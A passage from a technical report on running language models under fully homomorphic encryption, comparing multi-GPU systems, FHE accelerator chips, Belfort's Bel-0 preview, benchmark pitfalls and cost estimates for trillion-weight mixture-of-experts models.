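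In Cerium, the programmer decides which functions to split by limb and which independent parts of the program to run on separate GPUs, and the compiler removes unnecessary transfers. This reduced the data sent during bootstrapping by 44% compared with an earlier method.

TurboFHE makes these decisions automatically. It records the program as a graph of ciphertext operations, measures how long the operations and transfers take on the actual machine, and simulates different ways of dividing the work. It may compute an intermediate result on both GPUs if that is faster than sending it from one to the other. Finding a plan for Llama-3-8B on eight GPUs takes about three minutes, but the server can reuse the plan for every request.

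The table shows results for 128-token prompts. For Llama-3-8B, the time covers a single pass through the prompt, which gives only the first token of an answer.

| System | Model | GPUs | One GPU | All GPUs | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | BERT-Base | 4 A100s | 745 s | 192.8 s | 3.9 |
| Cerium | BERT-Base | 4 A100s | 66.1 s | 24.6 s | 2.7 |
| TurboFHE | BERT-Base | 4 A100s | 24.6 s | 10.1 s | 2.4 |
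| TurboFHE | BERT-Base | 8 RTX 5090s | 17.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.2 |
| TurboFHE | BERT-Base | 8 H100s | 15.0 s | 4.9 s | 3.0 |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100s | 370 s | 62 s | 6.0 |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 8 B200s | 241 s | 43 s | 5.6 |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100s | 94.5 s | 25.3 s | 3.7 |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 85.3 s | 21.6 s | 3.9 |

The systems with the best speedups from adding GPUs are also the slowest overall. AEGIS gets close to the ideal speedup on four GPUs but takes 19 times as long as TurboFHE. This is probably partly because slow arithmetic leaves plenty of time to send data in the background, while with faster arithmetic the same transfers take up a larger share of the time. Running time is therefore a better guide for a buyer than speedup.

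The two Llama-3-8B systems also run different encrypted programs. TurboFHE's results are for a reimplementation of Park and colleagues' program, which they reported took 116 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 and 20 seconds on eight. When TurboFHE ran one layer of Cerium's program, the layer ran 6.2 times as fast on eight H100s as on one, compared with 5.6 times under Cerium itself. So most of the speed difference between the two systems comes from the encrypted program.

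### Why eight GPUs aren't eight times as fast

Softmax and normalization need several bootstraps in a row, and each must finish before the next can start, even if another GPU is free. Suppose that 16% of the work has to run on one GPU while the rest divides perfectly. Eight GPUs then take 16% + 84%/8 = 26.5% of the single-GPU time, a speedup of 3.8. TurboFHE achieved about this speedup for Llama-3-8B, although in practice several factors limit it.

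A single bootstrap is also hard to split across GPUs. Cerium takes 14.5 milliseconds on one B200 and 7.5 on eight. On RTX 5090s, You et al. found that Cerium's plan was 1.54 times as fast on four GPUs as on one, but only 1.34 times as fast on eight. Given eight RTX 4090s, TurboFHE uses only one for a bootstrap, because sending the data to a second would take more time than it would save. Giving each GPU a different ciphertext to bootstrap works better, as long as enough ciphertexts are ready at the same time.

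Encryption also increases the amount of data that has to move between GPUs. Gong and colleagues calculate that 1,024 tokens take up about 2 MB as unencrypted vectors and 1.3 GB as ciphertexts. At full speed, sending 1.3 GB takes about 3 milliseconds over the 450 GB/s links between the H100s that You and colleagues used, 21 milliseconds between RTX 5090s and 82 milliseconds between RTX 4090s. AI data centres already have fast links, so they have an advantage in moving ciphertexts even where their GPUs offer none.

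Some GPUs can also get less work than others. Cerium's plan for Llama-3-8B leaves one of eight GPUs idle during parts of the feed-forward network, and that GPU spends 54% of the whole run waiting. Under TurboFHE's plan, each GPU waits 11% to 23% of the time.

A service with many users could avoid most of these losses by giving each GPU a different prompt. Eight GPUs would then answer up to eight times as many prompts, but each user would wait as long as with one GPU. Each user also has separate evaluation keys, and a GPU can hold only a few users' keys at once.

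Encrypted weights would make the communication problem worse if a GPU had to convert every product of a weight and an activation. The server could instead add up many products first and convert only the sum. This has not been tested for a whole model on any of these multi-GPU systems.

### Chips that exist only in simulation

A chip designed for FHE can have thousands of units for modular multiplication, fixed circuits for NTTs and much more on-chip memory than a GPU. Researchers have published many such designs, but most of the reported speeds come from simulations.

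F1 was the first programmable design with an architecture dedicated to FHE, according to *SoK: Fully Homomorphic Encryption Accelerators* (2022). It has 64 MB of on-chip memory. The later designs CraterLake, ARK and SHARP have more. ARK's 588 MiB takes up 55% of the chip's area, and SHARP's memory of about 200 MiB takes up 49%.

Kim and colleagues trace the need for so much memory mainly to one step of bootstrapping, the matrix multiplication that moves coefficients into slots. This step comes right after the server raises the modulus, when ciphertexts take 24 MiB each and evaluation keys up to 60 MiB. The usual method keeps several rotated copies of the ciphertext on the chip at once.

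WHET splits the multiplication into more and simpler steps that need fewer copies, and compresses the unencrypted matrices. In simulation, it bootstraps 32,768 numbers in less than a millisecond, compared with 6.97 milliseconds for the fastest GPU result at that size in the parameters section. Image classifiers take 33 to 239 milliseconds. The unmodified programs take 301 to 1,447 seconds, but they run on a single processor thread, so the speedup of several thousand times is little evidence of how WHET compares with a GPU.

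*Cerium* offers a more useful comparison, between eight B200 GPUs and special-purpose designs running bootstrapping and a small image classifier. The GPUs roughly matched the simulated speed of CraterLake. ARK was 2.3 times as fast as the GPUs, and Cinnamon, a design with eight chips, was 4.4 times as fast. A single CraterLake or ARK chip might therefore match the speed of eight or more large GPUs, if it performed as well in reality as in simulation.

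The chip designs are less well tested on language models. *Cinnamon* simulates BERT-Base, but the CraterLake and ARK papers do not cover it. These chips follow a fixed schedule and, according to *Cerium*, cannot run models too large for their own memory, such as Llama-3-8B. A chip for frontier models would need to load weights from outside while it computes, as Cerium does on GPUs.

Ambitious memory systems also make a chip harder to manufacture. *BASALISC* (2022) describes a design that avoids them to reduce cost and risk. The chip fits within 150 mm² and uses ordinary DDR4 memory. Its combined memory bandwidth is about 51 GB per second, 1/65 of an H100's, and its designers expected this to limit programs that work with large amounts of data.

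### Chips that companies have built or announced

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded FHE chips through a programme called DPRIVE (Data Protection in Virtual Environments). DARPA chose Intel to work on the hardware, with Microsoft as another partner. Five years of work led to Heracles, which Intel demonstrated at a chip conference in February 2026.

| Developer | What exists | Workload measured | Baseline | Language model |
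|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Working research chip, Heracles | FHE operations and a ballot query | 24-core Xeon | None reported |
| Niobium | Chip in development | None reported | None | None reported |
| Cornami | Announced system, with DESILO | Unnamed language model | Unencrypted inference, without figures | Announced, without timings |
| Optalysys | Optical chip in development | None reported | None | None reported |
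| ChainMaker (China) | Announced chip | Encrypted data processing | Unnamed existing systems | None reported |

Intel's Heracles chip has 64 computing cores in an eight-by-eight grid and 48 GB of fast memory, according to daily.dev's *Intel's Heracles chip speeds up FHE computing*. It supports the CKKS, BGV and BFV schemes. Intel reports that it performs FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon server processor (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*).

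In the demonstration, a voter checked whether an encrypted database had recorded her ballot correctly. The query took 14 microseconds on Heracles and 15 milliseconds on the Xeon. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes on Heracles and 17 days on the Xeon.

These figures can't be extended to language models. A ballot query is a tiny computation, while a language model needs thousands of bootstraps and a constant supply of weights. Evaluation keys at the upper end of *Cerium*'s range would not fit in Heracles's memory. The Xeon is also a weak baseline for a buyer whose alternative is a GPU. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept rather than a useful product, and Intel has not announced plans to sell it.

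Niobium also grew out of DARPA-funded work, as Bits Bytes and Bricks' *Heracles and the FHE Hardware Race* (2026) explains. It has a $6.9 million contract with the South Korean chip designer Semifive to develop an accelerator that Samsung would manufacture with an 8-nanometre process. This process is older than the one Intel used for Heracles, so the chip should be cheaper but slower or less efficient.

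Cornami (2025) announced that it and the software company DESILO had deployed an encrypted language model running at "near plaintext speeds". This would be a far larger advance than any published GPU result, but the announcement does not name the model or include timings. The companies credit much of the speed to a method for multiplying encrypted data by unencrypted matrices, developed by Craig Gentry, now Cornami's chief scientist of algorithms. Such a method does not help when the weights are also encrypted. Even with unencrypted weights, the bootstraps and nonlinear functions must still be computed.

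Optalysys wants to use light for part of the computation. Optical devices can very quickly compute Fourier transforms, which are closely related to NTTs. But their results are analogue and have limited precision, and an NTT has to be exact, so the chip would have to combine many less precise results into an exact one. Communications of the ACM describes the chip as still in development.

In June 2026, the team behind ChainMaker, a Chinese blockchain platform, announced a chip that does some of its computing in memory so that it moves less data. Tian Ruiying (2026), in *“长安链”攻克同态加密计算加速芯片关键技术*, reports that the chip is more than ten times as efficient as leading Chinese and foreign systems, but doesn't name those systems. The chip is intended for encrypted database queries and tasks such as credit scoring for small businesses. Other Chinese groups work on GPUs instead, including You and colleagues,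 who developed TurboFHE in Jinan.

### Belfort's plans

Belfort currently uses GPUs. Its research preview, Bel-0, runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) announces a successor, Bel-1, for 2027. After that, Belfort plans to build special-purpose hardware, and it wants encrypted AI to cost less than an in-house model by 2029.

This is Belfort's goal, and the company has not published measurements from such a chip. Its success depends partly on what in-house models will cost by then, since ordinary AI hardware is also getting cheaper. Belfort also plans to design its Bel-1 model for encrypted computing from the start, so part of any saving may come from the model's design. A beneficiary promised a particular existing model could not count on the same saving.

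## Reading the published results

A published running time for an encrypted model may cover one layer or all of them, and one prompt or 256. All of the prompt may be encrypted, or only 3% of it. Unless noted otherwise, the systems in this section encrypt the user's input and leave the weights readable to the server.

### Questions to ask about a result

1. What is encrypted? In Themis, for example, Fan and colleagues encrypt the prompt and treat the weights as public information. Their running time is no guide to how long the model would take with encrypted weights.
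2. How much of the prompt is encrypted? Park and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B an input of 4,096 tokens, but the server could read the first 3,968. This suits requests that begin with general instructions and end with a short confidential part. It doesn't suit questions about a long confidential document.
3. Did every layer run, one after another, on real ciphertexts? Zhang and colleagues point out that the published time for NEXUS, an early encrypted transformer, is a sum of separately timed parts. The parts use packings that don't fit together, and the sum leaves out the conversions between them.
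4. Does the user have to stay online? Systems such as Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee combine homomorphic encryption with joint computation, so the user's computer exchanges data with the server throughout. PUMA, which relies on joint computation, ran LLaMA-7B. Their times are not comparable with those of a server that works alone.
5. How long does one user wait? Zhang and colleagues report 2.36 minutes per prompt for MOAI on BERT-base, but this is an amortized time for 256 prompts processed together. A single user would wait about 10 hours for the whole batch.
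6. What does the time leave out? Fan and colleagues' timing excludes splitting the prompt into tokens, looking up their vectors and encrypting them, all of which the user's computer does. Other timings exclude the encoding of the weights or the choice of the next token.
7. Did the accuracy test use encryption? Tests on an unencrypted model miss the errors that CKKS adds.
8. How strong is the encryption? As the parameters section showed, the settings for Themis probably give about 80 bits of security instead of the usual 128, which makes it faster.

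Multiplying the time for one layer by the number of layers is a quick check on a reported total. Themis took 11.12 seconds for a middle layer, so 32 layers would take 356 seconds, close to the 366.4 seconds that Fan and colleagues report for the full run. Park and colleagues measured 2.66 seconds for a layer, which gives 85.1 seconds for 32 layers. They report a total of 85 seconds, which leaves almost no time for anything after the last layer, such as computing the scores for the next token.

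Park and colleagues quote a MOAI time of 224.53 seconds for an 8-token prompt on Llama-3-8B, but this probably covers only a single layer. In MOAI's own timings, multiplying by the query matrix took 20.2 seconds, so that step alone would take 646 seconds over 32 layers.

### From handwritten digits to Llama

CryptoNets, which Ran Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues at Microsoft presented in 2016, was one of the first neural networks to run on encrypted data. It recognized handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The network was shallow enough to need no bootstrapping, and its activation function was x², which takes one multiplication. CryptoNets processed a batch of 4,096 images in about 250 seconds, which is 59,000 images an hour or an amortized 0.06 seconds per image, but processing a single image also took about 250 seconds.

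Deeper networks needed bootstrapping. In 2021 Joon-Woo Lee and colleagues used CKKS to run ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. One photograph took about three hours on a server processor. The following year, a better packing method cut this to 38 minutes on a single processor thread. Belfort later reported less than 200 milliseconds with its GPU software.

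Researchers then turned to transformers, starting with BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights that classifies text but does not write it. According to Zhang and colleagues, NEXUS was the first design that ran a transformer without the user's help during the computation. THOR ran the complete model in 602 seconds on one A100. Powerformer, which needs a retrained model, took about 344 seconds on one GPU. A later design by You and colleagues ran BERT-base in 24.6 seconds on one A100, 24 times as fast as THOR on the same type of GPU.

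GPT-2 small is about the same size as BERT-base but generates text. *EncryptedLLM*, the GPU implementation by de Castro and colleagues, timed one pass through GPT-2. Kanpak and Unat ran the whole generation loop under encryption in October 2026, though with random weights. By then, several groups had encrypted prompts for Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights, about 70 times as many as BERT-base.

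### Recent systems side by side

The GPU time in the table is the running time for the prompt multiplied by the number of GPUs. It is only a rough measure, because a B200 does more work per second than an A100.

| System | Model | Encrypted tokens | Hardware | Time | GPU time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 | One A100 | 602 s | 602 s |
| MOAI | BERT-base | 256 prompts of 128 | One GPU | 141 s amortized, about 10 hours for the batch | 141 s |
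| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s, then 33 s per new token | 680 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 128 | Eight B200s | 43 s | 344 s |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 366 s | 366 s |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 128 | Eight B200s | 4.8 s, then 0.6 s per new token | 38 s |

Dividing one published time by another can give the wrong speedup. The times in the table make MOAI 4.3 times as fast as THOR, but when Zhang and colleagues ran both in the same environment, MOAI took 52.8% less time, which makes it 2.1 times as fast. THOR must have taken about 300 seconds there, half its published time. So about half of the apparent speedup comes from a different machine or different software, and users get the rest only if their prompts are processed in large batches.

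Comparisons also go out of date quickly. Park and colleagues compared their 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090s with Cerium's 295 seconds on eight H100s, which are much more expensive. Cerium now takes 62 seconds on eight H100s, and its time on eight B200s has fallen from 134 seconds to 43. Cerium is now faster for 128 encrypted tokens, although Park and colleagues' program also processes 3,968 unencrypted tokens in its 85 seconds.

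Cerium and Themis use nearly the same amount of GPU time, but the user waits 43 seconds for Cerium and six minutes for Themis. Themis needs only one GPU, and its peak memory use of 58.9 GiB fits on an 80 GB card. For a large batch of prompts that isn't urgent, eight copies of Themis, each on its own GPU, would process about as many prompts per hour as one eight-GPU Cerium server. This comparison assumes the same security level, and Themis would be slower at 128 bits.

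### Bel-0

Belfort, a spin-off from the COSIC cryptography research group at KU Leuven in Belgium, released Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts using eight B200 GPUs, and anyone can try it on the web. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that Bel-0 uses CKKS with a stated security level of 128 bits, keeps the model's original weights, and runs all 32 layers under encryption.

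In the launch announcement, Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter, gives the speed as about two tokens per second, but the company's page on the system's limitations lists 1.7. The first token takes 4.8 seconds, so at 1.7 tokens per second a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Prompts can have up to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can have up to 513. At the same rate, the longest answer to a full-length prompt, 385 tokens, would take just under four minutes.

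Bel-0 handles one request at a time and keeps no history, so a follow-up question starts a new conversation. Belfort suggests using it for jobs that can wait, such as classifying documents or summarizing records overnight, but with a 128-token limit, the texts would have to be very short.

All users of the public preview share one published secret key, so De Poorter's statement that only the user holds the key to read the answer isn't true of the preview. On the demo page, Belfort invites visitors to try "a sensitive question" but also warns them not to submit real sensitive data.

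Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, so the preview doesn't technically need a shared key. But individual keys are inconvenient. Faisal says generating a user's keys takes about an hour. The user then has to upload about 45 GB of evaluation keys once, which takes another hour at 100 megabits per second.

### Checking Bel-0's claims

Faisal reports that the server picks each token under encryption, and Belfort's traffic figures support this. A request adds about 0.5 MB of network traffic, and streaming a 100-token answer raises the total to 1.4 MB, so each token adds about 9 kB. Sending back encrypted scores for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary would require four ciphertexts of 32,768 slots each, or several megabytes per answer token.

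The vectors for a 128-token prompt contain 524,288 numbers, so a 0.5 MB request would have room for about one byte per number, which is less than an encrypted number needs. The user's computer therefore probably sends encrypted token IDs, and the server looks up the vectors itself. If so, users don't need a copy of the embedding table.

Faisal reports that in a test with 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 and the unencrypted model picked different tokens in 0.028% of cases, or about 85 times. If a difference is equally likely at every position, a 385-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. The rest of the answer may then differ too, though it won't necessarily be worse. Faisal does not specify whether the test ran under encryption, but an encrypted run would have been feasible, taking about 50 hours at 1.7 tokens per second.

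De Poorter calls Bel-0 the first large language model that runs entirely on encrypted data. Whether it was first depends on the definition, since Kanpak and Unat had published their encrypted generation loop a month earlier. Their model was much smaller, had random weights and took about 18 minutes per token, or nine with a key-value cache. Bel-0 is the first that the public can use.

Bel-0 provides no proof that the server ran Llama 3.1 8B, but Belfort points out that ordinary cloud services don't either.

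### Why Bel-0 is faster than academic systems

De Poorter describes Bel-0 as more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. Faisal identifies the prototype as Sylph, which generates 0.083 tokens per second, or one every 12 seconds. Cachemir's 97 seconds per token on one A100 would also come to about 12 seconds if eight A100s divided the work perfectly. The 20-fold advantage is therefore plausible, but the systems being compared run on different hardware.

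Cerium and Bel-0 can be compared more fairly on processing the prompt, because both ran on eight B200s. Cerium took 43 seconds for 128 tokens, nine times as long as Bel-0 takes to produce its first token. A better encrypted program explains some of this difference, and hardware explains none of it. On eight H100s, You and colleagues ran a version of Park and colleagues' program in 25.3 seconds, compared with Cerium's 62. If the ratio were the same on B200s, the best academic time would be about 18 seconds, and Bel-0 would be between three and four times as fast.

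Bel-0's short, fixed context probably accounts for part of the remaining gap. Belfort says it chose a length that keeps the prompt and the key-value cache compact, and tuned the precision of the algorithms to that length. For longer contexts, it would have to split the prompt and the cache across several ciphertexts, make attention work across all of them, and tune the precision again. Each change would probably slow the system.

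The difference in context also helps explain why Bel-0 generates tokens 56 times as fast as the system built by Park and colleagues. Their system takes 33 seconds per token with a context of about 4,096 tokens, eight times Bel-0's limit. They also used RTX 4090s, which have about an eighth of a B200's memory bandwidth and exchange data over slower links.

Bel-0's three- to fourfold advantage in processing prompts is about what careful engineering for one model, one context length and one type of GPU might achieve, and Belfort writes that Bel-0 builds on known techniques. The shared key saves storage and preparation but doesn't explain the speed, because the server does the same arithmetic whichever key is in use. Retraining doesn't explain it either, since Bel-0 uses the original weights.

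### Eighty tokens per second on an ordinary processor

In April 2026, seven months before Bel-0, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference* (Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou, 2026) reported a speed of up to 80 tokens per second on a single Intel i9 processor, with a latency of 237 milliseconds and accuracies of up to 98%. That would be 47 times as fast as Bel-0 on eight B200s.

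According to the abstract, the encryption also secures "some of its layers", and the introduction explains that securing only selected components avoids unnecessary overhead. The other layers have to run on unencrypted data. If the server runs them, it has access to intermediate results from which it may be able to reconstruct the prompt. If the user runs them, the user needs the weights of those layers and has to stay online. Either way, this is a different task from running the whole model on encrypted data.

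A speed of 80 tokens per second rules out full encryption because it leaves the processor only 12.5 milliseconds per token. Abdennebi and colleagues use Zama's Concrete ML library, which computes activation functions with TFHE lookup tables. Looking up one 4-bit number with Zama's TFHE-rs takes about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Even running 30 lookups in parallel would allow only about 50 per token, but Llama 3 8B applies the activation function SiLU to 458,752 numbers per token.

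Even without encryption, 80 tokens per second would be surprising for a model of that size. At two bytes per weight, the processor would have to read 16 GB from memory for every token, or 1.3 TB per second. A desktop computer with an i9 reads roughly 90 GB per second. Compressing the weights to four bits each would reduce this to about 320 GB per second, which is still too much. The figure may therefore come from a smaller model, or from processing many tokens at once.

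To judge the paper's numbers, a reader also needs to know how the latency was measured and whether each result came from encrypted or simulated inference. At 80 tokens per second, 237 milliseconds is enough for about 19 tokens, so the latency either covers a whole passage or comes from a run slower than the peak speed. Concrete ML can simulate encrypted inference without encrypting anything, which is useful for testing accuracy but not for measuring speed.

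Partial encryption might still protect against an attacker who can see only certain parts of the computation. But the method does not deliver what the title and headline speed suggest, and comparing the 80 tokens with Bel-0's 1.7 would mislead readers about how practical encrypted models are.

### The 2026 survey and the gap to ordinary inference

The survey by Al Badawi and colleagues is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 20 CKKS-based systems that run language models of up to 8 billion weights without the user's participation. Only 20% of the implementations are model-preserving, or four if each system counts once. The rest retrain the model, replace parts of it or leave some of the prompt unencrypted.

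Al Badawi and colleagues argue that FHE can feasibly compute the nonlinear functions in modern models, contrary to earlier surveys of privacy technologies, and the 20 systems support this claim. They see running time as the main obstacle now, with encrypted inference about 10,000 times as slow as ordinary inference, and judge it impractical for many applications where a person waits for the answer.

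All four surveyors work at Duality Technologies, which develops privacy technology, so their caution about speed comes from within the field. They also released POLARIS, an open-source system meant as a model-preserving reference for others to build on. It currently runs only BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini, which are far smaller than the largest models in the survey.

The survey appeared in May 2026 and was last revised in June, so it predates Bel-0 by about six months. Faisal reports that Bel-0 is only about 70 times as slow as the same model without encryption. This implies a modest speed of about 120 tokens per second for the unencrypted model. An H100 can read the model's 16 GB of weights about 200 times per second, and eight B200s could read them much faster. The slowdown would be larger relative to a faster baseline.

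The factor of 70 also applies to the speed one user experiences. The gap in cost is larger because an ordinary server handles many users at once on the same GPUs, while Bel-0 reserves eight GPUs for one request. Faisal puts the cost of Bel-0 at more than 600 times that of the unencrypted model, but also gives figures of 2,800 tokens per dollar for Bel-0 and 5.6 million for the unencrypted model, which differ by a factor of 2,000.

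Belfort describes the 2,800 as an estimate for several users sharing one B200, so it is not the preview's current performance either. At 1.7 tokens per second, the preview generates about 6,100 tokens an hour. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, that comes to about 190 tokens per dollar, or 29,000 times the cost of ordinary inference. By this measure, the gap of about four orders of magnitude in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey has not closed, although the wait for an answer is much shorter.

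Sharing GPUs should help, but sharing will be harder if each user has their own keys. A B200 has room for only three or four 45 GB sets of evaluation keys, with little or no space left for the model. Users in the same organization could share a key, as Belfort plans to allow, if they accept that anyone with the key can decrypt the others' prompts.

### Results with encrypted weights

Published results for language models with encrypted weights are much rarer and involve tiny models. One example is *fhe-llm-demo*, a personal project written for a remote computing service called the Niobium Fog. The server never has the question or the weights in readable form.

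The model was trained on 20 pairs of questions and answers, and it can answer only questions it memorized. It has one feed-forward block and a vocabulary of 65 tokens. It produces all four positions of the answer in a single pass instead of using a generation loop. In a local test that performed the encrypted arithmetic, the decrypted answer was "paris". The project's documentation states these limits and describes the program as a demonstration of capability, not a general-purpose language model.

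Its vectors have 16 entries, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, so a square weight matrix has 256 weights, compared with 16.8 million for the corresponding matrix in Llama. Chen and colleagues' digit classifier is better documented but has only three layers and no attention. Neither program had to load hundreds of gigabytes of encrypted weights, as any server running Llama with encrypted weights would.

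## Estimating the cost for a frontier-size model

Bel-0 and the largest models in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey have about 8 billion weights. Developers don't disclose the sizes of the leading closed models, but some open-weight models have about a trillion weights, 125 times as many as Bel-0. The estimates in this section are new calculations from published figures, not measurements. Until the part on encrypted weights, they assume that only the user's input is encrypted.

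This estimate uses Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as its example. Its weights are open, according to *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, a benchmark report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of each layer's feed-forward networks (the experts) for each token. Moonshot says the original Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Assuming the same for K2.5, an unencrypted server uses only about 3% of the weights per token.

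### How the cost grows

Doubling the number of layers doubles nearly all the work. Doubling the width, meaning the length of each token's vector, quadruples the number of weights in a square matrix but only doubles the amount of data to bootstrap. A longer context doesn't change the weight matrices but adds work in attention.

Kanpak and Unat's formula for the number of bootstraps shows these effects. The table splits their projections for one generated token, with a key-value cache and 33 tokens of context:

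| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 |
| Numbers in a token's vector | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Ciphertexts needed for 33 tokens | 9 | 17 |
| Attention: 8 × layers × ciphertexts | 2,304 | 10,880 |
| Rest of the layers: 59 × layers | 1,888 | 4,720 |
| Final steps | 68 | 68 |
| Total bootstraps | 4,260 | 15,668 |

The larger model has almost nine times as many weights but needs 3.7 times as many bootstraps. At 368.4 milliseconds each on an H100, 15,668 bootstraps take 1.6 hours per token. The real time would be longer, because this estimate leaves out the weight matrices and all other computation. With 2,048 tokens of context, the bootstrapping time rises 42-fold, to almost three days per token.

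Measured times also grow more slowly than the number of weights. On one H100, You et al. processed a 128-token prompt in 15.0 seconds with BERT-Base and 94.5 seconds with Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B took about six times as long with about 70 times as many weights, although the two encrypted programs use different methods. The growth probably becomes steeper in larger models, where weight matrices take up most of the time.

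Kanpak and Unat point out that mixtures of experts need a different bootstrap formula. Each expert has its own activation function, so a server that runs all the experts must bootstrap more numbers as well as multiply more weights.

### Scaling up Bel-0

Bel-0 generates 1.7 tokens per second on eight B200s. The simplest estimate assumes that the time per token is proportional to the number of weights the server uses, and that the server has to run every expert:

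1. A trillion weights divided by 8 billion is 125.
2. Bel-0 takes 1/1.7 = 0.59 seconds per token, so the larger model takes 125 × 0.59 = 73.5 seconds.
3. An answer of 10,000 tokens, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length, takes 735,000 seconds, or 8.5 days.

The first token would take about 10 minutes, compared with 4.8 seconds for Bel-0. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

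| Assumption | Time per token | 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time proportional to all the weights | 74 s | 8.5 days |
| Half of Bel-0's time grows with the weights, and the other half only doubles | 37 s | 4.3 days |
| Each token takes 20% longer because of a long context | 88 s | 10.2 days |
| The server sees the router's choices and uses 32 billion weights | 2.4 s | 6.5 hours |
| A 70-billion-weight model without experts | 5.1 s | 14 hours |

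The split in the second row comes from Fan and colleagues' Themis, where the weight matrices took about half of a middle layer's time. The split is probably optimistic here, because running every expert also multiplies the number of activation functions.

The 20% in the third row comes from the *ROSETTA* paper, in which a version of *Cachemir* took about 20% longer per token with 8,192 tokens of context than with 512. Bel-0 stops at 513 tokens. With Kanpak and Unat's packing, the same increase in context would multiply the number of bootstraps for Llama-3-8B by about 15. Even with efficient packing, Cachemir's cache for Llama-3-8B would take about 166 GB at 10,000 tokens, nearly all the memory of a B200.

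The assumption that eight GPUs are enough is also generous. Eight B200s have about 1.4 TB of memory in total, while a trillion weights take 2 TB at two bytes each. The server could load the weights from its main memory for each token. This would take about 4 seconds over eight PCIe 5.0 links, at the 63 GB per second that You and colleagues list for each link, which is short compared with 74 seconds. But if the server stored the weights in encoded form, as Cerium does, they would take about 123 TB, even with Cerium's compression. Loading them would take about four minutes per token, so the server would have to encode the weights on the GPUs instead.

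Kanpak and Unat's projection of 15,668 bootstraps per token provides a rough check on the 70-billion-weight row. If each bootstrap took 14.5 milliseconds, as Cerium's do on one B200, and the work were split perfectly across eight GPUs, bootstrapping would take 28 seconds per token, more than five times the 5.1 seconds in the table. Bel-0's rate therefore already implies far fewer or faster bootstraps than the published academic methods, and the table's estimate holds only if Belfort can keep that advantage in a much larger model.

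### Why the server has to run every expert

Letting the server see which experts the router chose would cut the time from 8.5 days to 6.5 hours, but it would also reveal much of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from the expert choices alone, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the web. Adding noise to the choices reduced the attack's accuracy but did not stop the attack.

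Even the number of tokens each expert receives leaks information about the input. In *CipherGenome*, Yang and Liu (2026) used these counts to guess which of 16 groups of organisms a DNA sequence came from, and were right 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

The safe but slow solution is for the server to run every expert and multiply each output by an encrypted weight, which is zero for the experts the router did not choose. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoMoE*, calculate that this takes 15 times as much expert computation for QWenMoE, which uses 4 of its 60 experts per token. For Kimi K2.5, the ratio of total to active weights gives a factor of about 31.

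### Ways to hide the choice

Zhou and colleagues make every expert process the same number of tokens, whatever the router chooses. With m tokens, n experts and k experts per token, each expert processes the average, mk/n tokens. For example, if eight tokens each go to one of four experts, every expert processes two. If the router assigns five tokens to an expert, it keeps the two with the highest router scores and drops the other three. If an expert gets only one token, it also processes a dummy token.

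Dropping tokens at random lowered accuracy by up to 7%, but choosing which ones to drop by router score kept 99.2% of the original accuracy on average. The method was 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast as running every expert on every token. It combines homomorphic encryption with joint computation, so the user's computer has to take part throughout.

This method works well for prompts but not for generating text one token at a time. With one token and 60 experts, each expert receives 4/60 of a token on average, but no expert can process less than one token or dummy, so all 60 still have to run. The saving starts at two tokens and reaches the full factor of 15 only with 15 or more. During generation, these tokens would have to come from different users, whose data is normally encrypted under different keys.

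*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects the expert's weights before using them. Suppose three experts have the weights 2, 5 and 7 in the same position, and the encrypted choice is (0, 1, 0). The server computes 0 × 2 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 7 and gets an encrypted 5 without learning which expert it came from. It repeats this for every position, then runs only the resulting encrypted expert. In the paper's tests, a model 63 times as large took 15.2 times as long.

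Their method also requires the user's participation, and it saves less when there is only one token. Selecting the expert takes one multiplication for each weight of every expert, as many as running all the experts on a single token. The server can't skip any experts, because that would reveal that the router had not chosen them. With selection, though, the server computes activation functions only for the chosen expert.

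Yang and Liu avoid the problem by having the user's computer do more of the work. Their model, which processes DNA sequences, has 15.1 billion weights, and 95.8% of them belong to the experts. The user's computer runs everything else, including the attention layers, the router and the activation functions. It encrypts the tokens and sends them to the servers that hold the chosen experts. These servers only multiply by weight matrices, so they need no bootstrapping or polynomial approximations.

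To hide the counts, the user's computer adds dummy tokens until every expert in a layer receives the same number. This lowered the accuracy of guessing the organism from 54.9% to 8.9%. Processing 1,024 tokens took 8.23 seconds with the dummies. That is about six times the 1.33 seconds it took without encryption, which is a very small slowdown for FHE.

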